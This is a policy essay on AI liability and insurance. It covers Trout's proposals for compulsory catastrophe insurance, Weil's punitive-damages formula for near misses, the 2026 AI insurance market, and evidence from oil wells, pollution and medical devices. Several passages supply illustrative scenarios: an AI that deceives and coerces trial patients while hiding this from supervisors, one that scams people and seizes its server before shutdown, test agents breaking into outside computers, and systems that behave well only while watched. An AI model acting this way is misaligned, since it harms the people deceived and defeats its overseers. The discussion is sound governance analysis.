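Spreading a loss among policyholders does not prevent it, and moral hazard can make it more likely. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) sets out the conditions under which insurance still reduces harm. Cristian Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up, but he says it did not fund the research.

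His test compares the care companies take with insurance to the care they would take without it. If liability, customers and self-interest already led a company to take the right amount of care, insurance could only weaken its incentive to do so. Insurers can improve matters only where something has already distorted the company's decisions. Such distortions include being judgment-proof, a race for market share, overconfidence among founders, and the hope that the government will bail the company out.

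Companies may also neglect safety work that mostly benefits others. A post from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) illustrates this with house fires. Making one house fire-resistant also protects the houses next door, but the owner ignores that benefit when deciding what to spend. An insurer that covers the whole street gains from the added protection, so it has more reason to pay for the work. Similarly, an insurer that covered every frontier developer would benefit if a safety method spread from one company to the rest.

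The insurer must then do enough to outweigh the moral hazard. It can inspect the policyholder, set an individual premium, require precautions as a condition of cover, or refuse a claim after gross negligence. Some insurers also fund safety research or lobby for stricter regulation. But Trout also cites cases in which insurers underpriced risk to win market share, or encouraged policyholders to comply superficially and hide information.

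He concludes that insurance can help most with catastrophic harm to outsiders. Customers already punish companies for dangerous products, and companies have more reason to guard against small, frequent losses than against disasters they have never seen. This is encouraging for research, where most potential victims have no connection to the laboratory.

For frontier AI, Trout proposes compulsory insurance that covers only catastrophes, with high limits and a single specialised insurer for the few largest developers. Ideally the insurer would be a mutual, owned by its policyholders. A single insurer would have no rival to undercut it and would benefit from any safety research it paid for. He would bar pure captives, which insure only the company that owns them, because buying from one amounts to self-insurance. He thinks this scheme would do more good than a broad duty to hold a little cover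 for everything.

In an earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout took the nuclear industry as his model and argued that developers' liability for AI catastrophes should be strict, limited and exclusive. Strict liability lets an insurer price the danger itself instead of guessing whether a jury would find fault. A limit on liability means the insurer knows the most it could lose. Exclusive liability makes the developer alone responsible for the damages, and not the companies that adapt the model or run it as an agent, so the insurer knows whose conduct to inspect.

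Exclusivity has a drawback, because those other companies also make decisions that affect the risk. A bank that gives an agent unrestricted access to its payment system may be better placed than the developer to prevent a disaster, but under this rule it would owe outsiders nothing. The developer could refuse to supply customers who take such risks, but it would first have to find out about the risks. A mutual's owners would be the companies it was supposed to discipline, and they might agree to keep premiums low and inspections lenient. But each would have to help pay for a rival's catastrophe, which is a good reason to insist that the rival be careful.

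### The AI insurance market in late 2026

Insurers have mostly been moving away from AI risk. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy language for American insurers, published forms that let them exclude generative AI from general liability cover. *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*, by lawyers writing in Bloomberg Law, cites a count of 2,369 such exclusions that insurers had filed across 49 states by the middle of the year. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of requests to exclude AI-related damage. Insurers may not apply every exclusion they are permitted to use. AIG told a regulator that it had no immediate plans to apply the exclusions it had requested, according to aicentral's *The coverage gap*.

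The main fear is that many claims will arrive at once. According to aicentral, citing the Financial Times, an executive at the broker Aon thought insurers could absorb a loss of $400m or $500m at one company, but could not price the risk of a fault in a widely used model that harmed thousands of businesses on the same day. Insurance normally works because policyholders' losses are independent of each other, and they stop being independent when everyone relies on the same few models.

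Some insurers sell AI cover, and demand for it is strong. The Geneva Association (2025), an insurance research body, surveyed 600 people involved in buying corporate insurance, and more than 90 per cent saw a need for cover against generative AI risks. Risk & Insurance's *AI Risk Is Here* reports that HSB, part of the reinsurer Munich Re, has introduced AI general liability cover. But Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that Munich Re's policy for model errors is capped at $50m. The head of Testudo, a company that sells AI insurance, told the paper that the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that such cover does not exist.

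The new policies can also leave gaps. Bloomberg Law describes some that cover a listed model only for its declared purpose, and others that exclude systems whose workings the policyholder cannot explain. Either condition could defeat a claim over an agent that broke out of a test. Cyber insurance may not fill the gap, because it usually excludes bodily injury and physical damage, according to Digi24's *Avertismentul Anthropic*. It might cover the billing firm's corrupted records but not a patient injured because of them.

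Large developers therefore carry much of the risk themselves. In October 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had about $300m of insurance for emerging AI risks and was considering using investors' money to meet larger claims. Anthropic was already paying part of a $1.5bn settlement with authors from its own funds.

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October, before its planned share sale, and amended it on 2 November. The filing warns that after a catastrophic AI incident "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might have enough capacity or expertise to cover the harm (reproduced in National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*). It calls the insurance market "nascent and evolving" and says the company may be unable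 to buy some cover on reasonable terms, or at all.

There are reasons to discount such warnings somewhat. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes a finance professor who says that companies going public commonly list a wide range of risks, and investors have a harder time suing a company that has warned them. Executives who sell AI insurance also have a reason to describe a large unmet need. Still, a developer that could easily insure its worst losses would have little to gain from telling investors they may be uninsurable, and the low coverage limits of the policies on sale support the claim.

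Anthropic has more than enough money to pay ordinary legal claims. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, puts its funds at about $131bn, thirteen times the cost of the $10bn laboratory escape. But not all of that would be available to victims. *Anthropic's S-1*, in the National Law Review, counts $895.4bn of contractual obligations, so after a disaster victims might have to compete with the company's suppliers for the money. A company of this size already has a financial reason to prevent a $1bn accident. That incentive fails for losses in the hundreds of billions, which no insurer will cover either.

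The effect of a legal duty to hold insurance would depend heavily on the amount required. A $50m policy would barely alter what a company with $131bn stands to lose. It might still lead to an outside inspection, since Hindustan Times reports that insurers often test a model before covering it, but an insurer with only $50m at stake will not pay for a very thorough one. A duty to hold $100bn of cover would halt frontier development, because nobody sells that much.

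Governments could supply the missing insurance, and some in the industry have asked the United States to provide a backstop. Officials would then have to set the premium, facing the same uncertain odds and political pressure as they would in setting the state charge for pathogen research. If they charged nothing, the backstop would subsidize the companies that create the most risk. Weil's proposal for punitive damages avoids the need for such insurance by making companies pay more for smaller accidents, where they can afford the damages.

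## Punitive damages for near misses

No court can collect damages after a large enough catastrophe, because the company responsible would be bankrupt or nobody would be left to sue. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) therefore proposes that courts collect earlier. When a system does limited harm in a way that suggests it could have done far worse, the court would award compensatory damages for the actual harm and punitive damages for the expected cost of the catastrophe that did not happen. Part of the punitive award could go to a fund for AI safety.

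His main example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its human supervisors. The patients fall ill and sue. The system was willing to deceive people to reach its goal, and the damage may have stayed small only because the goal was narrow or the system planned a short way ahead. The company that deployed it could not have been sure beforehand that the damage would stay small.

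### The formula

Weil gives the calculation in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages to Mitigate Catastrophic AI Risk*. The punitive damages S for one claimant are

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA).

N is the expected harm from the company's conduct that no court could make it pay for. CP is the claimant's compensatory damages, and CT is all the compensable harm that the conduct was expected to cause. EP is an elasticity that measures how much precautions against the claimant's injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. EP is 1 if precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they cut that risk by only 10 per cent. EA is the average elasticity for all the compensable harms.

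Suppose that training and deploying a model carries a 1-in-100-million chance of killing all 8 billion people. At $10m a life, roughly the figure American regulators use, the expected harm N is $0.8bn. Suppose also that only one kind of near miss is possible, with a 1 per cent chance of occurring. EP and EA are then equal and cancel out. If the near miss happens, the actual damages are 100 times the amount expected beforehand, so the claimants together receive 100 × $0.8bn, or $80bn. The award has to be this large because the company has only a 1 per cent chance of paying it, which makes its expected payment $0.8bn, the same as the expected harm.

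The elasticities matter when near misses differ. Suppose the model could harm outsiders either by deceiving its supervisors or by misreading dates and cancelling hospital appointments. Each has a 1 per cent chance of happening and both would do the same damage, but EP is 1 for the deception and 0.2 for the misread dates. The average is 0.6, so the punitive award would be about $67bn after the deception and $13bn after the cancelled appointments. The company's expected payment is still $0.8bn, but preventing deception would now remove most of it.

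The numerical example in Weil's *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) omits the division by the chance of a near miss. Weil supposes that 100 trial patients each suffer $100,000 of harm, and that deploying the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a $1tn catastrophe. He divides the expected catastrophic harm of $2bn among the patients, giving each $20m in punitive damages. But if such a lawsuit had only a 1 per cent chance of arising, the company would have expected to pay $20m in total for a $2bn risk. The company bears the whole risk only if CT is the harm expected in advance, as Weil defines it, rather than the harm the system has actually done, which he suggests using as an estimate.

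### Awards that no company could pay

The award rises in proportion to the chance of catastrophe.

| Chance of extinction | Expected harm | Award if a near miss is certain | Award if a near miss has a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | $0.8bn | $0.8bn | $80bn |
| 1 in 1 million | $80bn | $80bn | $8tn |
| 1 in 10,000 | $8tn | $8tn | $800tn |

Anthropic, with about $131bn, could pay $80bn, but nobody could pay $8tn. Even if a near miss were certain, Anthropic could not pay the damages for an extinction risk above about 1 in 600,000. Above that level, it has no more to lose from a model ten times as dangerous. Filan told Weil that many people put the chance of doom from AI development in general above 10 per cent. A single system might account for only a small part of that, but even a thousandth of it would be far more than damages could cover. The proposal therefore works best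 if the risk of extinction is very small.

A ruinous award could also encourage recklessness. The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, describes a developer that has caused more harm than it can pay for and is awaiting judgment. It has little left to lose, so it may gamble on a riskier project that could earn enough to keep it in business. His example concerns compensation, but a company facing an $8tn punitive award would have the same reason to gamble.

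Weil's answer is compulsory insurance, with the amount of cover increasing with a model's dangerous capabilities. A regulator would estimate the worst harm the model could do and set the amount of cover. A developer that could neither buy an affordable policy nor raise enough capital from investors instead could not deploy the model. In the interview with Filan, Weil said that the largest policies were around $10bn, so courts might start by treating any larger harm as uninsurable. If a company showed that it could buy $100bn of cover, ordinary compensatory damages would deal with harms up to that level, and only harms above it would count towards N.

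This would stop companies from deploying models whose damage they could not pay for, but insurers sell so little cover that a strict requirement would act as a ban. Weil accepts that some models would stay off the market for this reason, and he calls the scheme "a bit of a hybrid" between liability and regulation. The regulator would still have to judge how dangerous a model was before anyone had been hurt, a judgment that liability was supposed to leave to the companies. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, adds that strict liability could make insurance against injury so much more expensive that it harmed the people it was meant to protect.

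Another option is to make rival developers share the damages that one company cannot pay. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes this as shared residual liability. Each company would have a financial reason to make its competitors safer, for instance by giving them its safety tools. Like the pool for nuclear accidents, the scheme would raise the amount available to victims. It might cover an award of a few hundred billion dollars, but not one of $8tn.

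### Whether warnings would come first

Punitive damages can deter a company only if it expects a near miss before a catastrophe. Weil thinks few near misses, or even none, need to happen, provided that companies believe one is likely and take precautions to avoid it. Besides the clinical trial, he imagines a system that scams people online to gather resources and takes over the server it runs on before someone shuts it down. The 2026 incidents in which AI agents under test broke into outside companies' computers may be real near misses.

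Filan objected that a very capable system might either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it, with nothing in between. Weil agreed that liability would then be too weak, but he thinks it more likely that small differences between systems would produce a range of failures, so that even if one dangerous system gave no warning, a very similar one would. But a system that understands it is being observed has a reason to behave well until it can no longer be stopped, so near misses may be most common among systems too limited to cause a catastrophe. Weil concedes in *The limits of liability* (2024) that his mechanism would not reduce uninsurable risks that are unlikely to produce warnings.

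Companies could also prevent near misses, which serve as warnings, without reducing the chance of catastrophe. Weil's formula is designed to discourage this. If a company makes a near miss ten times less likely in this way, CT falls and the award becomes ten times larger, so the expected punitive payment stays the same. This works only if the company can pay the larger award. In the worked case, a company with $131bn that cut the chance of a near miss from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would face an award of $800bn. It could pay at most $131bn, so its expected payment would fall from $800m to $131m, and to zero if it eliminated near misses altogether.

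Weil told Filan that he worries about companies removing the small harms without solving the larger problem. The elasticities encourage a company to focus on the near misses most closely tied to the catastrophic risk. But they only divide the total punitive damages among near misses, so they cannot help if the company has learned to avoid all near misses without reducing the catastrophic risk.

A company can also avoid finding out how dangerous its model is. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) warned that developers might not investigate or document risks, because a claimant could use the records to prove negligence. It suggested strict liability as one remedy. But even with strict liability, the records would matter under Weil's proposal, because a test that revealed a dangerous ability would raise the estimate of N. Weil would base N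 partly on what the company should have known, so ignorance would not be a complete defence, but a court would struggle to establish what a test that nobody ran would have shown.

Ramakrishnan proposes that a developer that harms someone should pay additional damages if it failed to look for and disclose the incident or did not employ independent investigators. His version is more practical because a court could decide whether a company had hired an outside investigator much more easily than it could estimate the odds of extinction. However, he doubts that any such change would fully offset developers' incentive not to look for incidents.

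### What juries and courts would have to accept

A jury would normally set the award after hearing experts from both sides. Weil suggests that researchers list the ways a model could cause a catastrophe, then test whether the model is capable of each and how likely it would be to try. Multiplying these probabilities by the harm and adding the results would give a minimum for N, since the researchers might miss some possibilities. The economist Robin Hanson has instead proposed a fixed formula, in which damages rise with the number of warning signs present from a checklist. Weil finds the weights arbitrary and points out that many of the signs are matters of degree.

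Weil argues that jurors need not be accurate as long as they are not biased in one direction, because companies respond to the award they expect on average. This is not quite right when an award could exceed what the company can pay. Suppose the correct award is $80bn, but half of juries would award nothing and half would award $160bn. The average award would be correct, but a company with $131bn would expect to pay only $65.5bn. There is also no record of past extinctions to show whether a jury should have put the risk at 1 in a million or 1 in 100 million.

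Weil replies that regulators also have to estimate the risk, and before anyone has seen the system fail. But a jury has less of an advantage than this implies, because it must judge what a reasonable company would have believed when it trained or deployed the model. Weil says that the failure can help experts decide which dangers to examine and may reveal what the company should have known, but that it should not by itself raise their estimate of the odds. Regulators can also manage with rougher estimates. An official can require a company to close an unnecessary network connection without knowing whether the chance of extinction is 1 in a million or 1 in 100 million, while the damages would differ a hundredfold between those two estimates.

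American law is another obstacle. Courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, not for ordinary negligence. They also interpret the constitutional guarantee of due process as limiting the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages. In Weil's clinical trial, that ratio is 200 to 1. If the near miss in the worked case did $10m of damage, the ratio would be 8,000 to 1. Weil says some precedents support high ratios, but he thinks courts are unlikely to make the changes he wants. Polinsky and Shavell argued long ago that punitive damages should make up for the injurer's chance of escaping a lawsuit, whether or not the injurer was malicious, but courts did not follow them.

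A state legislature could remove the requirement of malice. Weil thinks a statute might also answer part of the constitutional objection, because companies would know in advance what they could owe. The statute might also have to change how courts value deaths. In almost every state, relatives can sue for what they lost when someone died, but nobody can recover damages for what the life was worth to the person who died. Taken literally, this rule would set the damages for a quick and painless human extinction at zero. Weil admits that legislatures almost never make it easier to sue, but he hopes his proposal will seem moderate if politicians begin to consider banning large models.

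### The centre of AI governance or a way to fill gaps

Van der Merwe and colleagues support regulating frontier AI in the United States, and think liability should fill the gap until then. If they had to choose one, they would probably choose regulation. They accept that courts can adapt to new facts and may be harder for industry to influence than a single agency. But injuries are hard to trace and very large damages are hard to collect, and they point out that cases can also take years. The companies most eager to release models may also be those that most underestimate the danger, so the threat of damages would deter them least.

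Weil replies that a legislature could set the liability rules before the first case, and that an insurer would correct a company's optimism. He also argues that regulators are good at enforcing known precautions but cannot order companies to discover new ones, whereas strict liability would give companies a reason to look for them. For the same reason, he opposes capping liability for AI accidents as is done for nuclear accidents. Regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, so victims mainly need compensation, but AI developers still need a reason to prevent the worst accidents.

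The two sides differ less in practice than the titles of their articles suggest. Both want legislation to improve liability law, and both see a role for insurance and some direct regulation. Weil accepts that developers might move to countries with weaker laws, and that damages would have little influence on a government that had taken over an AI company.

Weil differs from van der Merwe and colleagues mainly over who can identify useful precautions. If only the companies can, it makes sense to give them a financial reason to find precautions and use them. If outsiders already know of precautions that some companies neglect, regulators can require them. How often near misses occur also matters, because without them Weil's plan depends almost entirely on compulsory insurance. On the largest risks, van der Merwe and colleagues have the stronger case, since a regulator can act before any accident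 has happened and even if no company could pay for a catastrophe.

Weil has not changed his position. Harvard College (2026) advertised a talk in February at which he was to defend liability as the "central pillar" of AI governance, along with the same insurance requirements and punitive damages. His original paper, now called *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, is due to appear in the *Oregon Law Review* in 2027.

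Ramakrishnan has changed his emphasis twice. His September 2024 newspaper article, "Tort Law Is the Best Way to Regulate AI", suggested that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. In a 2026 article, written when models were finding serious flaws in widely used software, he called liability alone "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse" and said that regulation was urgently needed. He still defends negligence as the main basis for lawsuits against developers, partly because strict liability could deter them from releasing models whose benefits go mostly to others. He wrote the 2026 article alone, so it does not show whether van der Merwe and Anderljung have changed their minds.

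## What liability did to safety and innovation in other industries

Weil and his critics disagree about how AI companies would respond to the threat of damages. Companies in other industries have faced that threat for decades, and economists have measured what happened when a new law or court ruling suddenly raised or lowered it. Most of these studies compare affected companies with similar unaffected ones, before and after the change. The harms they examine, such as leaking wells and faulty implants, happen often enough to be counted and are usually small enough to be insured. Neither is true of a pandemic from a laboratory, so the results apply only partly to risky research.

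### Bonds for oil and gas wells in Texas

An old oil or gas well can contaminate groundwater and leak methane unless someone plugs it. According to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*, plugging typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000 per well. Around 2000, a fifth of Texas operators had yearly revenues below about $27,000 (in 2010 dollars), so many were judgment-proof, meaning they had too little money to pay for the damage they caused, and could leave the bill to the state by going bankrupt. A 2001 law required operators to hold a bond or similar cover for damage their own assets couldn't pay for. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains that insurers base the premium on an operator's finances and safety record.

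Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, measured the effects of requiring operators in Texas to hold a bond. Each operator had to comply when it renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The Railroad Commission of Texas, which regulates the industry, had assigned the renewal months, so operators could not choose their own deadlines. Boomhower could therefore compare the output of operators that already had to hold a bond with the output of those that did not yet have to.

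Many small operators left. Among operators already producing before 1997, 14.9 per cent exited in the year the rule took effect, compared with 9.2 per cent the year before and 5.5 per cent the year after. The exit rate reached 28.3 per cent among the smallest fifth of operators but barely changed among the largest fifth.

Environmental harm fell sharply after the law. Operators that went out of business left behind about three orphan wells (unplugged wells with no solvent owner) a month, down from about 16. The rate at which operators broke water protection rules fell by about a quarter. Blowouts, which are uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well, fell by 69 per cent relative to the number of active drilling rigs. Boomhower could not match blowouts to individual operators, so that figure compares the whole state before and after the law. When he checked it against neighbouring Louisiana,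 the estimate fell to 51 per cent.

Some of this improvement came from better practice and some from the worst operators leaving. The American Economic Association reports that large drillers' violations did not noticeably change, as one would expect if they could already pay for the damage they caused.

The smallest 80 per cent of operators cut their output by about 5 per cent when the rule began to apply to them. This had little effect on the industry as a whole, because the largest operator produced as much as 2,000 of that group's biggest operators combined. The smallest 60 per cent of operators also transferred 12.8 per cent of their most productive leases to other operators that year, compared with 3.9 per cent in the surrounding years. Boomhower concludes that most of the production moved to larger companies with better environmental records, and that the production that stopped was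 expensive and may have cost society more than it was worth.

The bonds restrained the industry, although more than a quarter of its smallest operators left within a year. They worked less well as a permanent solution. Insurance Journal's *Low-Producing Oil Wells Cause Headaches for Texans* (2026) reports that Texas has a record backlog of more than 11,000 orphan wells, and another 159,000 inactive wells that could be added to it. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes Heritage Standard, a small company that the city of Midland accused of polluting its groundwater. Regulators ordered the company to clean up, but it filed for bankruptcy in 2010 and left six wells for the state to plug.

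One reason is that Texas set the required amounts in the early 1990s, and they now fall far short of the cost of plugging, according to Oil & Gas Watch. Another is that companies can sell a liability along with the well. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) found that low-revenue wells across the United States are especially likely to pass to low-revenue companies. Wells that change hands then produce about as much as others but are less likely to be plugged. A duty to insure research would face the same problem if a large AI company could hand its most dangerous tests to a contractor with few assets and a small policy.

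### Pollution by companies that could escape or postpone payment

A parent company can put dangerous work into a subsidiary, a separate company that it owns. If the subsidiary goes bankrupt, the parent normally loses only what it invested. Some appeals courts had weakened this protection under Superfund, the American law on toxic waste, by making parents pay to clean up a bankrupt subsidiary's site if they controlled the subsidiary or could have controlled it. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court rejected this test and held that a parent was liable as an operator only if it had run the polluting plant directly.

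The ruling changed the law in some regions but not in those where courts already took the narrower view. Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used this difference to study how companies behaved once their liability shrank. Their data covered the plants of 6,953 parent companies, and they compared plants that had the same parent or used the same chemicals but were in different regions.

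Over the next five years, plants whose parents had gained protection released 5 to 9 per cent more toxic chemicals into the ground than the other plants. They also made 15 to 17 per cent fewer changes to equipment and production processes to reduce pollution. Akey and Appel found no measurable change in production or employment. The extra pollution came mainly from financially weak subsidiaries, which were the most likely to leave a bill that their parents would previously have had to pay.

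The old rule had therefore made these companies take more care without detectably reducing their output, and removing it increased pollution but not production. Akey and Appel suggest that this is because the cost of controlling ground pollution is mostly fixed, so it does not make each extra tonne of product more expensive. Some laboratory precautions also have mostly fixed costs. An airlock costs about the same whether the laboratory runs ten experiments a year or fifty, so a university that has bought one has no reason to run fewer. A safety check that adds a month to every experiment would reduce output much more.

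Bankruptcy still limited how much companies paid. Superfund cleanups cost $43m on average, but the government claimed $4.8bn from Lyondell, $3.6bn from Asarco and $2.1bn from Chemtura. All three filed for bankruptcy, and the government recovered only a fraction of its claims.

DuPont had plenty of money, but the threat of lawsuits still failed to stop it from polluting. From 1951 to 2013, its plant in West Virginia released PFOA, a toxic chemical used to make Teflon. PFOA does not break down, and it builds up in the blood. In 1984, DuPont's staff quietly tested local tap water and found PFOA in it. Executives met to consider whether to stop using the chemical or incinerate the waste, but they decided to carry on as before, and the company then more than doubled production.

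Shapira and Zingales (2026), in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, reconstructed this decision from internal documents that came out in later lawsuits. The incinerator would have cost $1m to build and $1m a year to run, or $18.8m in total at its 1984 value. They put the cost of the pollution to the health of 70,000 people living nearby at $369m, so society would clearly have gained from the incinerator, even without counting damage to the environment or to people who lived further away.

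DuPont agreed to pay more than $1.1bn, mostly in settlements around 2005 and in 2017. Shapira and Zingales discount the payments at 9.8 per cent a year, the return on safe government debt in 1984, which reduces them to about $100m. The incinerator would have cost about $19m, so an executive who cared only about shareholders would have bought it only if the chance of having to pay was above about 19 per cent.

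The table applies the same discount rate to a single payment of $1.14bn to show how much the delay mattered.

| When DuPont pays $1.14bn | Value of the payment in 1984 | Chance of paying needed to justify the incinerator |
|---|---|---|
| After 5 years | $717m | 3% |
| After 15 years | $281m | 7% |
| After 33 years | $52m | 36% |

Shapira and Zingales doubt that DuPont's executives thought the chance of being caught was as high as 19 per cent. Companies were hiding a great deal from the Environmental Protection Agency at the time. When the agency offered reduced penalties for late reports in 1991, it received 11,000, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years. DuPont was also unlucky that the farmers whose cattle had died near one of its landfills found a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies and could spot a passing reference to PFOA among tens of thousands of documents.

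The calculation shows that polluting could have been profitable, but not that anyone at the meeting made the calculation. The executives knew that PFOA was toxic, and people in the company called it their "number one legal issue". But the memo of the meeting records a consensus that long-term low exposure was not a health hazard. The executives may have talked themselves into believing this. If so, even a prompt and certain penalty might have deterred them less than the table suggests. The case also has no comparison group, and Shapira and Zingales chose it because deterrence had failed in a company where they would have expected it to work.

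For decades, liability did not protect the people living around the plant. Larger damages might not have helped, because they would also have given DuPont more reason to hide what it knew. Shapira and Zingales prefer measures that bring information out sooner, including rewards for insiders who sue on the public's behalf. They would also have courts add interest at the company's own discount rate from the date of the harm, so that the company would save nothing by paying 33 years later.

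Other evidence is more favourable to liability. Akey and Appel cite studies from 2002 that found fewer environmental accidents and better compliance with regulations under strict liability. These findings are consistent with DuPont's case, because accidents such as spills are easier to notice and trace than a chemical that causes cancer twenty years later. Break-ins by AI agents are also easier to notice and trace than the harm from PFOA was, but an outbreak of disputed origin presents a problem closer to PFOA's.

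### Medical devices and the doctors who use them

In theory, liability could either discourage or encourage innovation. The prospect of lawsuits makes a new product less profitable, but it also makes a safer design worth more. Critics of American liability law have long said that it discourages innovation. The management scholar Michael Porter wrote in 1990 that it was "so extreme and uncertain as to retard innovation".

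In 1993, Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore examined how product liability affected research spending, using data on large American manufacturers in the 1980s. Companies that paid more for liability insurance spent more on research relative to their size, but research spending fell where insurance costs were very high. The correlation suggests that moderate liability encourages companies to improve their products, but does not establish it. Companies that launch many new products may pay higher premiums because insurers know little about those products.

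Better evidence comes from states that reduced the amount doctors could expect to pay for malpractice, for instance by capping damages. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found in 2017 that patenting of medical devices fell significantly in these states compared with the others, whereas it should have risen if liability held back invention. Their explanation is that surgeons who might be sued want equipment that makes mistakes less likely, and demand for it falls when the threat weakens. Doctors' liability had therefore affected what manufacturers invented.

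*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2026) examines lawsuits against manufacturers themselves. It follows 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020 and compares device categories that faced mass lawsuits with those that did not. The lawsuits lasted about seven years on average. While one was active, a defendant was about 40 per cent less likely to apply for approval of a new product in the same category. Competitors in that category also introduced fewer products, though the drop was smaller.

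The decline did not spread to other categories, even technically similar ones, and it ended soon after the litigation did. Galasso and Luo found no fall in patenting, which suggests that companies delayed products rather than giving up research. They had a legal reason to wait, because a claimant can use a redesign as evidence that the original was defective. The products released during and after the lawsuits were safer, with fewer reports of death and injury linked to them, and the companies filed more patents related to safety.

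Companies might attract more lawsuits when they run out of new ideas, so Galasso and Luo looked for differences in litigation that had other causes. Between 1999 and 2019, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) kept some reports of device injuries in a database that the public could not see, and lawsuits were less likely where reports were hidden. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court blocked most state-law claims against devices that go through the FDA's strictest review, and lawsuits over those devices became less common. With both changes, as in the main comparison, there were fewer new products where there was more litigation.

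The lawsuits restrained these companies but also led to a long pause in some product categories. They relied on evidence collected by a regulator, since patients and their lawyers found many of the problems in the FDA's public database. Liability for laboratory accidents would need a similar public source of information to work in the same way.

### The suppliers that stopped selling

Lawsuits disrupted the supply of materials for medical implants in the 1990s. Vitek, the leading American maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its products failed. Its patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied one of the raw materials and had far more money. Silicone suppliers faced a similar wave of lawsuits over breast implants. Large chemical companies had previously sold to implant makers after warning them that the makers were responsible for testing the finished product. Many now stopped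 selling to them, and makers of heart valves and other devices not involved in the lawsuits lost their materials too.

Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, compared patenting of implants and other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants because demand for those might have fallen anyway. After 1990, patenting of the remaining implants fell by 36 per cent relative to other devices. The decline began immediately and grew as more suppliers withdrew.

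To test whether the decline came from patients' fear of implants or manufacturers' fear of being sued themselves, Galasso and Luo compared American companies with foreign ones, which sold to the same patients but could more easily buy materials from suppliers abroad. The American companies' patenting still fell significantly relative to that of the foreign companies. Approvals of new implants also declined, so the drop was not confined to early ideas.

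The chemical companies themselves kept inventing. Galasso and Luo found no fall in the companies' polymer patents, even at DuPont, because implants were a small part of the market for these materials. Patients who might have used the missing devices lost the most. Galasso and Luo put this loss at $4.1bn a year or more, though they do not subtract the benefit of fewer failed implants.

Congress responded with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998, which protects suppliers from liability as long as they take no part in designing or making the implant. Patenting began a gradual recovery four or five years later. Galasso and Luo present the recovery as an illustration of the Act's effect rather than a measurement of it. They also found no later surge of patents to make up for the missing ones, which suggests that companies had abandoned many ideas rather than postponed them.

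Implant research continued, but the episode came closer to halting it than to moderating it. The 36 per cent fall was large and affected safe devices as well as dangerous ones, because suppliers left the whole business instead of assessing which implants were likely to fail.

Something similar had happened with childhood vaccines a few years earlier. Parents sued over injuries they attributed to the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, and two of its three American manufacturers left the market. The third estimated that its possible liability was 200 times its yearly sales of the vaccine, according to the Supreme Court in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011). Millions of healthy children receive vaccines, so even a very rare injury, or a common illness that happens to follow an injection, can produce many claims against a cheap product.

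The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 set up a public fund, paid for by a tax on each dose, that compensates families for vaccine injuries whether or not the manufacturer was at fault. Families must apply to the fund before they can sue, and the Supreme Court held in *Bruesewitz* that they cannot sue over a vaccine's design. Amy Finkelstein found in a 2004 study, summarised by Galasso and Luo, that clinical trials of new vaccines increased 2.5-fold after three policies designed to increase the use of existing ones. One of these was the 1986 Act, but the other two directly increased demand for particular vaccines, so the figure does not isolate the effect of relief from lawsuits.

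Like the flat charge that Farquhar and colleagues considered for pathogen research, the tax does not reward precautions. The FDA has to enforce safety instead, through licensing and inspection. This is reasonable for vaccines, which regulators test thoroughly before anyone sells them. Frontier AI models have no equivalent licensing system, so a similar fund for them would mostly remove an incentive for safety without replacing it.

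### When companies improve a product and when they leave

The device makers and the polymer suppliers both faced expensive lawsuits over medical products, but the makers developed safer devices while the suppliers left the market. Even a company that takes the right precautions must pay for them and for the expected damages that remain, a total of x* + p(x*)L in the earlier model of care. It will stay in a market only if its profit there, before these costs, is larger than that total.

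Suppose a heart-valve maker earns $20m a year before damages and expects to pay $5m in damages. A redesign costing $1m a year would cut the damages to $2m, so the maker pays for it and keeps $17m a year. Its polymer supplier earns only $100,000 a year from the valves and cannot change their design. If the supplier expects to pay $300,000 a year in damages because the maker might go bankrupt, it stops selling to the maker. Unless the maker can find another supplier, it loses the $17m and patients lose the valves.

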